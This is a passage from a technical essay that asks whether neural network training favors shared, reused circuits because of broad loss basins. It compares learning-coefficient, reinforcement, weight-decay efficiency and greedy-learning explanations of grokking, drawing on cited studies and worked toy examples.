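After the networks had learned the rule, the learning coefficient kept falling until it leveled off, while the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or total curvature, began to rise again. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks became simpler but steeper along the directions that still mattered. This would resemble the shared price list, which has fewer constraints but more curvature in each shared price. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, a study using total curvature could reach the opposite conclusion from one using the learning coefficient.

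The theory in the same paper is harder to square with the reuse argument. For $K$ hidden units, its formula for a generic solution that has learned the rule is

$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1),$$

while the coefficient for memorization lies between $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac12pK$. In the main experiment, the rule would have a coefficient of 80,896 and memorization one between about 2,783 and 27,136. Memorization would therefore have the broader basin. The researchers allow for a trained network that effectively uses fewer distinct units, each of which contributes 79 to the coefficient. With 343 or fewer, the rule falls below the upper limit for memorization, but it takes 35 or fewer to fall below the whole range.

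The comparison is somewhat biased against the rule, because the memorization formula holds all 108,544 first-layer weights fixed and ignores any constraints on them. Still, the evidence that the rule has the broader basin comes from the measured curves, not these formulas.

Those measurements can't confirm the formulas' absolute values either. The researchers set $n\beta$ to 30, so an estimate of 80,896 would require the average loss to rise by about 2,700 during the random walk. That exceeds the loss of a network that always outputs zero, whether one averages the loss over examples or sums it over the training set. The researchers keep the settings fixed and interpret the values only up to an unknown scale, which still allows comparisons between networks.

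The studies also found different effects of width. In the quadratic networks, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, so the researchers concluded that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare units. In the hackathon project, larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. The architectures, training and sampling settings all differed, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. This matters because the theoretical benefit of sharing depends on how much keeping spare units silent narrows the basin.

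These experiments support a link between learning a reusable rule and having a lower coefficient, but they don't isolate the effect of reuse, because a network that memorizes and one that has learned the rule compute different functions. The random tables don't allow a shared solution at all. No study seems to have measured circuit reuse and the learning coefficient in the same networks while keeping the function fixed. Researchers could start with the price-list task by training many networks on it, using ablations to count how many tasks depend on each slot, and checking whether the estimated coefficient falls from about 500 toward 95 as sharing increases.

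### Flatness and insensitivity to small changes

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown studied compression in their experiments, which is different from Hebbar's merging of training inputs. The version of their paper published in 2026 defines compression as the degree to which activations concentrate when an input changes slightly. For example, the function $\sin(100\pi x)$ maps every whole number to zero, so it merges whole-number inputs completely, but near each of them its output changes about 314 times as fast as its input. The function $0.001x$ is very insensitive to small changes but never merges two inputs.

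For squared error at a perfect fit, averaging their inequality over the training inputs leads to

$$\text{average sensitivity}\;\le\;\|W\|\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{S},$$

where $W$ again contains the first-layer weights and $S$ is the sharpness, or total curvature. If $S$ falls by a factor of 100 and the weights keep their size, the upper limit on sensitivity falls by a factor of 10. The inequality works in only one direction, so an insensitive network need not be flat. As the two-weight network showed, rescaling the weights can raise the sharpness without changing the function.

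Chen and colleagues tested whether sharpness and sensitivity are correlated by training 100 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying the learning rate, batch size and random initialization. The two were positively correlated throughout. The upper limit in the formula correlated less reliably with sensitivity, sometimes negatively, because it also depends on the size of the first-layer weights. Sensitivity summed over all layers correlated positively with its own upper limit in all cases.

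They also examined 181 vision transformers that others had trained. Sharper models tended to be more sensitive only when the measures accounted for the scale of the weights and inputs, and even then there were clusters of outliers in two model families. In the smaller networks, sharpness was more closely related to compression than to the gap between training and test performance. These results make it plausible that a flat minimum gives a network some robustness to small changes. The experiments did not test whether networks that merge training inputs have flatter basins, or whether a circuit serves many tasks.

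### Why distant weights do not mean narrow basins

Another way to study the space of solutions is to train many networks on the same task and compare them. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, most with 128 hidden units. They used four tasks, such as remembering the last signal on a channel or tracking position from speed and direction, and trained 50 networks in each condition. "Solution degeneracy" in the title means variation between trained networks, not the presence of free directions.

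The researchers made the tasks harder by adding independent channels, making the network remember something for longer, or requiring an additional output. On harder tasks, the networks' *dynamics*, the way their activity evolves over time, became more alike, but their weights became less alike. To measure the difference between two networks' recurrent weights, the researchers matched the hidden units as well as possible, then took the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights.

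Huang and colleagues suggest that each solution to a harder task may occupy a thinner slice of a higher-dimensional space, so the minima lie further apart. Huang and Rajan (2026) call this a hypothesis in a later summary. The original study did not measure the volume around any network, so it does not establish that harder tasks have narrower basins.

Trained networks can also end up further apart in a *broader* basin. Suppose training leaves each free direction at a random value between −1 and 1. Two networks then typically differ by $\sqrt{2F/3}$, where $F$ is the number of free directions. In the price-list example, the design with ten copies has 100 free directions, so two trained networks would typically be about 8 apart. The shared design, whose basin has far more volume, has 910 free directions, so two networks would typically be about 25 apart.

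Some of the distance is unrelated to the task, since the recurrent weights of two 128-unit networks are typically about 9 apart before training, without matching their units. Huang and colleagues found that training moves networks further from their starting points on harder tasks, which they offer as a second explanation for the growing distance. When they directly increased how much the networks changed their internal features during training, the weights again became less alike and the dynamics more alike.

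Symmetries also add to the distance. Matching the units removes differences in their order, but these networks use tanh units, which have another symmetry. Flipping the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit, except its connection to itself, leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks that differ only in this way can look far apart.

Wider networks had more similar weights, but the measure of distance used would fall with width even if training did nothing. To compare networks of different sizes, it divides the distance between two networks' weights by the number of recurrent weights. That number grows with the square of the width, which is faster than the distance between two untrained networks grows. The finding that wider networks had more similar dynamics does not depend on this division.

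A network that gets a second channel could build a second copy of its memory circuit or use one circuit for both. This difference is more relevant to the reuse argument, but the study doesn't distinguish the two cases, and similar dynamics are compatible with either.

### Do more free directions predict which solution training finds?

In 2022, Hebbar tested the last step of the argument directly, using networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples. These were small enough to compare the solutions that training found with the dimension of the solution set and the complexity of the circuit. Neither was very predictive of which solution training would find. Hebbar reported this in the original post without giving the number of runs or the size of any effect.

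These networks may have been too small to show the effect. With 20 parameters and four examples, a solution ordinarily has 16 free directions. If one behavioral gradient becomes redundant and the direction it constrained becomes free, the solution has 17. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the extra direction multiplies the volume by about 100, but a hundred separate regions of the narrower kind could cancel this gain. Sharing one price list among ten tasks frees 810 directions, and differences in the number of regions are much less likely to cancel that advantage.

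Larger networks did not support the argument either. In further experiments on very small datasets, Hebbar found that the more parameters a network had relative to its data, the less often training reached a solution with dependent gradients. Hebbar guessed that additional parameters make more of the less flat basins available.

A simple count makes this guess plausible. Four gradients with 20 entries each, one per parameter, are dependent only if one of them is a combination of the other three, which in general requires 17 numerical coincidences. With 40 parameters, it requires 37. ReLU units that are off can produce dependence without any coincidence, because they set many entries to zero at once, but low-rank solutions that don't rely on such units become rarer as the network grows. If the guess is right, each low-rank solution may still be broader than its neighbors but be vastly outnumbered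 by higher-rank solutions.

The larger networks also behaved more consistently across runs on new inputs. The function they converged on looked natural to Hebbar, but no simple circuit could reproduce it. Hebbar suspected a connection with the theory of extremely wide networks, in which training barely changes the behavioral gradients, but admitted to being "currently quite confused".

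## Does training favor reused circuits because their basins are broad?

Even if reused circuits have broad basins and training usually finds these circuits, the breadth of their basins may not be the reason. A circuit that serves many examples also gets gradient updates from all of them, and it may need smaller weights than many separate circuits would. Either of these could lead training to reuse circuits even if basin volume had no influence.

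### Learning the rule long after fitting the data

Most of the debate concerns *grokking*, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. These networks already get every training example right before they switch from memorized answers to the general rule, so a gain in training accuracy can't explain the switch.

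One explanation is that training drifts among low-loss settings until it enters the broader basin of the rule. In 2022, Beren Millidge suggested a version of this in which training is a random walk among optimal solutions. Estimated learning coefficients fall as networks grok, but this could be a by-product of the switch to the rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* distinguishes the coefficient, which ranks basins by how strongly a Bayesian learner would prefer them, from the training dynamics, which determine when a network moves between them.

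The best evidence that training favors solutions with large volume comes from random sampling, which can't favor solutions for any other reason. According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, networks drawn at random and kept only if they fit the training data also generalize, and their predictions correlate with those of trained networks. But different learning methods often agree when they fit the same data, since most of them handle typical examples better than outliers. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training and random sampling favor a solution for the same reason.

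### More examples, more reinforcement

Quintin Pope, who made that last point, proposed a different explanation in 2022. Each training example pushes the network toward circuits that help on that example, so a circuit that helps on many examples is reinforced more often. Updates on other examples can also damage a circuit, and a circuit that helps on few examples has fewer chances to recover.

In Pope's example, a transformer has to memorize the answers to two inputs. It could use two attention heads, each detecting one input and writing its answer, or a single head that detects either input and writes the matching answer. Both designs only memorize and would probably fail on new inputs. But two examples reinforce the shared head, while only one reinforces each separate head.

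A small model shows what this does. A head has to recognize an input and write an answer, so let its contribution be the product of two weights. Give the network the shared head and both private heads, start every weight at $\epsilon_0$, and train the total output on each input toward 1. If $u$ is the size of the shared head's weights and $v$ that of the private heads', gradient descent with very small steps keeps

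$$\frac{u}{\epsilon_0}=\left(\frac{v}{\epsilon_0}\right)^2,$$

because the shared head's weights grow at twice the percentage rate. Training stops when $u^2+v^2=1$, which gives:

| Starting size of every weight | Final share of the output from the shared head |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

The model has no weight decay or noise, and basin volume does little to explain the result, since every solution has a learning coefficient of 1. Reinforcement alone is enough to make training favor reused circuits, provided the weights start small.

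In this model, making an input rare delays sharing but doesn't prevent it. If one input makes up 99% of the data, the shared head and that input's private head grow almost equally fast, and each supplies about half the answer when the network first gets the common input right. As the network learns the rare input, the shared head's share of the answer rises to the same 99% as before.

Pope explained grokking in the same way. Memorizing circuits form first because they are easy to learn, but each works for only one example. They gradually merge into more general circuits until one computes the actual rule. Noise and weight decay help by breaking down circuits that get little reinforcement, which fits Power and colleagues' finding that both speed up generalization.

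### Rohin Shah's alternative

Rohin Shah had offered another explanation. Memorizing every answer takes a complicated function, so a network that memorizes might give the right answers a probability of only 0.95. The rule is simpler, so a network that uses it can give them a probability of 0.99. In his account, the network soon memorizes the data, then training changes its weights more or less at random until it implements the rule, after which its confidence rises quickly.

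This explanation depends on loss rather than volume. The average loss is 0.051 when the correct answer gets a probability of 0.95, and 0.010 when it gets 0.99. With 3,000 examples, even a Bayesian learner would favor the lower loss over an advantage of about 15 in the learning coefficient.

Pope objected that the switch looks sudden only because the plots have a logarithmic time axis. Also, the loss on new inputs starts to fall thousands of steps before the training loss does, so a drop in training loss doesn't seem to start the improvement. Shah agreed that this evidence was important and that the alternative didn't predict it.

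Shah suggested testing whether learning the rule is slow only because memorization has left tiny gradients. If so, raising the learning rate once grokking starts should speed up grokking in proportion. In a commenter's first run, on modular addition, a tenfold increase cut the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, which Shah took as fairly strong support for this explanation. However, the test data may have contained training sums with the two numbers swapped, which would have made the task easier.

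Further runs didn't fit the prediction. Pope raised the learning rate after 1,000 steps and found that a fiftyfold increase sped up generalization, while a tenfold increase kept it from finishing. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the commenter found that higher rates never helped. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well when used from the start, but switching to it during grokking destroyed the network's progress. Shah gave up the prediction. Pope had argued that faster convergence wouldn't favor either explanation, so this didn't vindicate Pope.

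*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests one reason such experiments are hard to interpret. Its results depended on the size of the updates relative to the weights. Raising the learning rate tenfold changes this ratio about as much as shrinking the weights tenfold, so one change can be mistaken for the other.

### A race between pathways

Pope's argument has a more exact counterpart in Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*. They study networks whose layers are linear but whose pathways switch on and off depending on the task. There are $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, so $M^2$ possible routes between them, and every route needs the same mapping. Each route could have its own hidden pathway, or $P$ routes could share one. The strengths of the outer layers, $B_1$, and of the hidden layer, $B_2$, then grow as

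$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_2B_1E,\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2E,$$

where $E$ is the remaining error and $\tau$ sets the time scale. With ten kinds of input and output, the factor for the hidden layer is 0.01 if every route has its own pathway, 0.04 if groups of four share, and 1 if all 100 do. When several arrangements coexist in a network, the one that shares most learns fastest and does most of the work by the time the error is gone.

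Saxe and colleagues trained only some of the routes to test whether sharing helps on new ones. Once they trained about 40%, the network also handled the rest almost perfectly. They found the same with up to 10,000 tasks made by transforming handwritten digits and small photographs. But the networks generalized this way only when their initial weights were small. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes equally well without developing a shared representation, and they failed on the others.

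The dependence on starting size is awkward for the volume explanation, because changing the initial weights doesn't change the loss or the volume of any low-loss region. One could reply that a network with large weights finds a solution nearby and never explores the rest of the space. That may be true, but then the starting point determines the outcome, and volume matters only among the solutions that training can easily reach. (The researchers chose by hand which pathways switch on for which task, so their theory doesn't explain how an ordinary network would learn the switching.)

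The same idea applies without separate pathways. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, argued that similar examples have similar gradients, which add up, so training favors changes that help many examples at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures how similar the gradients are by their *coherence*, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. For 100 examples with gradients of equal length, coherence is 1 if the gradients are identical and 0.01 if they are all perpendicular to each other, since the average gradient is then a tenth as long as each individual one.

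This helps explain why the rival explanations are hard to separate. For squared error, the gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of its behavioral gradient. When examples share a circuit in a way that makes their behavioral gradients parallel, their loss gradients add up to a larger update if the errors have the same sign. Parallel gradients also impose fewer independent constraints on the parameters, which can broaden the basin. So the network may learn the shared circuit quickly and have a broad basin without either causing the other.

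*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training. Once the network gets most examples right, a few difficult ones dominate the gradient. The objection matters for grokking, which happens after the network has fitted all its training data.

In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (ICLR 2026), Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues extended the idea to language models. They propose that gradients shared between examples lead to shared solutions, which generalize because they are shared. To test this, they studied how circuits emerge during training and concluded that shared gradients can explain both this emergence and generalization. Their mechanism doesn't need broad basins, but finding shared gradients where circuits form wouldn't rule out a role for basin volume, since parallel gradients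 can also broaden a basin.

### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

Another explanation starts from weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits (the raw scores behind a classifier's probabilities) with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When predictions are correct, larger logits make them more confident and lower the loss, but they usually require larger weights, which increase the penalty. If two circuits both fit the data, training can lower the total loss, including the penalty, by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

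Grokking then requires three conditions: the network has both a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which they could control each circuit's speed and efficiency. The simulation showed grokking when all three conditions held. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both circuits were learned at the same speed, it fell immediately.

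Each new example gives the memorizing circuit more to store, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows. The general circuit doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. To test this, the researchers trained transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions, until the models generalized. They then continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call *ungrokking*. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to that size, as they had predicted.

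They also expected that, near the critical size, a network might keep a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended with middling accuracy. However, networks that had already learned the rule reached an accuracy of about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network starting from scratch needed about 2,000. They concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the outcome also depends on which circuits training happens to find.

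Basin volume could also explain ungrokking. In the hackathon measurements on modular addition, each memorized pair added about 1 to the learning coefficient, while the coefficient for the rule depended on the modulus. The rule's basin should therefore be broader than memorization's when the dataset is large enough, and narrower when it is small enough. This crossover wouldn't depend much on the strength of weight decay either.

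### Small weights or broad basins?

Norm measures how far a solution lies from the origin of parameter space, and volume measures how much room there is around it. The price lists show how the two can differ. Suppose ten tasks need one list whose entries form a vector of length $\|p\|$. If each design divides its size between prices and routing weights in the cheapest way, the sums of squared weights are:

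$$\text{ten copies: }20\,\|p\|,\qquad\text{one shared list: }2\sqrt{10}\,\|p\|\approx6.3\,\|p\|.$$

With ten slots, weight decay and volume both favor the shared list. With 109 or more slots, the learning coefficient no longer favors sharing, but weight decay still does by a factor of about three, because the extra slots can be empty and the smallest norms stay the same.

Weight decay and Bayesian learning also treat unread slots differently. Filling nine of them with unrelated content leaves the learning coefficient at 95 but increases the norm, so weight decay would empty them. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would nearly always leave something in them, because there are far more ways to fill a slot than to leave it empty.

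Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since Power and colleagues had already observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their account was incomplete and suggested that gradient descent might have a similar preference of its own. Later experiments showed that a falling norm isn't necessary either. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites modular addition networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same on its modular arithmetic tasks, where the solutions that generalized had larger norms than the initial networks.

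The weight norm may still determine when grokking happens if weight decay is present. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared six combinations of architecture, activation function and regularization. In all six, the norm fell quickly toward a low plateau, and grokking occurred when the norm was near that plateau. Weight decay and the activation function affected how soon the norm reached it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reviews work in which transformers whose weights could take only two or three values grokked modular addition with weight decay but not without it.

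But a correlation between norm and grokking doesn't show which causes the other, because a network that has found the rule can shrink its weights without fitting the data worse. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tested this by periodically scaling the weights back to their original norm. The networks still generalized, quickly and consistently, whereas networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do as well. This suggests that weight decay helps at least partly by making updates larger relative to the weights.

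*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm plays a causal role, but it also describes experiments in which penalties favoring sparse or low-rank weights led to grokking. A low-rank penalty favors the shared price list directly, whatever the size of the weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) goes further, arguing that the norm is only a poor stand-in for complexity, which it measures by how far the network can be compressed. This is closer to the volume explanation, since solutions that take up more of parameter space need fewer bits to specify.

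Other evidence is hard to explain by either volume or efficiency. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained networks without weight decay for about ten million steps. The networks learned to generalize but later lost that ability, although the training data hadn't changed. If the general rule had the broader basin and training spent time in each basin in proportion to its volume, the networks should usually have stayed in the rule's basin.

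We can't determine from the shape of the learning curves whether training favors reused circuits because their basins are broad. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model simple enough to analyze mathematically and finds that initialization, weight decay, sample size and other factors can produce similar curves through different mechanisms.

### Picking the low-hanging fruit

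All these explanations give some reason to expect training to end with a general circuit. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that it often won't, because gradient descent is greedy. Once a circuit lowers the loss, refining it or adding another is easier than starting again with a different design. Training may therefore end with many partial solutions even where a single general solution would be simpler.

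Suppose one solution consists of two circuits with ten constrained parameters each, and each circuit lowers the loss by itself. Another solution constrains only 19 parameters but lowers the loss only when all 19 are right. If each parameter has a one in ten chance of being right, the second solution has ten times the volume. But guessing takes about $10^{19}$ attempts to find it, and only about $2\times10^{10}$ to find the two circuits one after the other. Gradient descent is much better than guessing, but it also needs intermediate steps that lower the loss.

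The researchers created images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. Both indicated the correct label, so a network could have classified the images using either one alone. It learned to use both, at similar rates.

Learning both circuits fits the greedy account, but a Bayesian learner would probably learn both too. In the researchers' illustration, each circuit is certain about 90% of the images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, for an average loss of 0.23. If the two circuits' hard cases are independent, using both reduces the loss to 0.023. The researchers put the effective dimension of each task at roughly 100, so the second circuit would add about 50 to the learning coefficient. With 60,000 examples, this would raise the free energy by about 550, while the lower loss would reduce it by about 12,400. Although the circuits look redundant, the second still lowers the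 loss, so learning both isn't evidence that training prefers narrow solutions.

The researchers had expected to find a direction in the loss landscape around the trained network in which they could weaken one circuit without raising the loss, but found sloped canyons, where the loss is low with one circuit and falls further as the network adds the other. A network can therefore learn one circuit and then continue downhill to the second. In modular addition, however, circuits often formed in pairs or triples, which the researchers admit is unlikely if the network simply learns them one at a time.

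The important question for reuse is whether training can later replace separate circuits with a shared one. A commenter on Pope's post compared this to metals, whose small crystals often never merge into one large crystal because the energy barrier is too high, even though the large crystal would have lower energy. Another replied that a network with room for both algorithms can gradually strengthen one and weaken the other. But this requires the second algorithm to be there already, so the first commenter saw it as pruning.

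The price lists have no such barrier, since the ten copies and the shared list are parts of one valley. But the loss is constant along the valley, so its gradient doesn't move the network along it. Weight decay does, because the routing weights shrink steadily as each task comes to read evenly from all ten copies, which amounts to sharing one list. Random noise might also move the network. Without either, the network would keep ten separate copies.

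### A simple solution that training can't find

Dmitry Vaintrob gave a more extreme example in the discussion by Lucius and colleagues. In a *parity* problem, each input is labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. For 100-bit inputs, the solution takes 100 bits to describe, each marking whether one input bit belongs to the subset. A looped network could reuse one small circuit for every input bit, flipping its answer whenever it reads a one in the subset. Simple linear algebra can identify the subset from slightly more than 100 random examples.

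Gradient descent gets almost no signal from the data about which subset is the hidden one. Any wrong subset, even one that differs by a single bit, gives the correct label on exactly half of all inputs, so a nearly correct subset does no better than guessing. For a typical subset among the $2^{100}$ possibilities, the part of the gradient that could identify it is about $2^{-50}$, or $10^{-15}$, of the gradient's normal scale. Even with a trillion examples, sampling noise would be about a billion times larger than that part.

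Vaintrob concluded that a solution needs a "learning story", a path from an ordinary starting point on which each step improves on the last, and that training favors efficient solutions only *locally*, among modifications of what the network already has. A network that had learned language and logic might solve parity in a more roundabout way, but it wouldn't find the solution that a Bayesian learner would favor most. Bushnaq, whose slides had prompted the discussion, agreed.

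Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. If we write bits as 1 and −1, parity is the product of the bits in the subset. Vaintrob points out that a long product is much easier to learn if it extends a shorter one that the network has already learned. So $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ should be easier to learn than $x_1+x_2x_3+x_4x_5x_6$, even though both have one term each of length 1, 2 and 3. The learning coefficient doesn't account for how learning one term makes the next easier to learn.

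### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the training process:

| What favors the shared circuit | Without weight decay | With more gradient noise | When some of the examples that use it become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | The preference remains | Training reaches the broader basin sooner | The advantage shrinks as those examples stop constraining the weights |
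| Reinforcement | Sharing still wins if weights start small, though leftovers may persist | Rarely used private circuits decay faster | Sharing takes longer |
| Efficiency | No preference, unless something else penalizes norm | Little effect on which circuit wins | Little change if the number of different examples stays the same |

The low-hanging fruit account predicts that the outcome depends more on what the network can learn first than on any of these changes. Making an example common should make the network more likely to learn a circuit for it early, and the network may then keep that circuit. Splitting a task into easier stages should help the network find a shared solution it would otherwise miss, even though the final task and the volume around each solution stay the same.

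The changes are hard to make one at a time. Weight decay also affects the size of updates relative to the weights, so an experiment would have to rescale the weights or adjust the learning rate to compensate. Changing the batch size alters both the noise and the number of updates in each pass through the data.

Widening the price-list network from 10 slots to 109 avoids some of these problems, because it removes the learning coefficient's preference for sharing but keeps the other reasons to share. If volume were responsible, the wider network should share less often. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang et al., 2026) gives reason to expect that it won't. In that paper's theory, gradient descent learns progressively more complex solutions, and the structure of the data can lead it to low-rank weights. Ten tasks that need the same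 list require only one independent pattern, so a linear network that starts with small weights should learn that pattern and stop, and would therefore share the list at either width.
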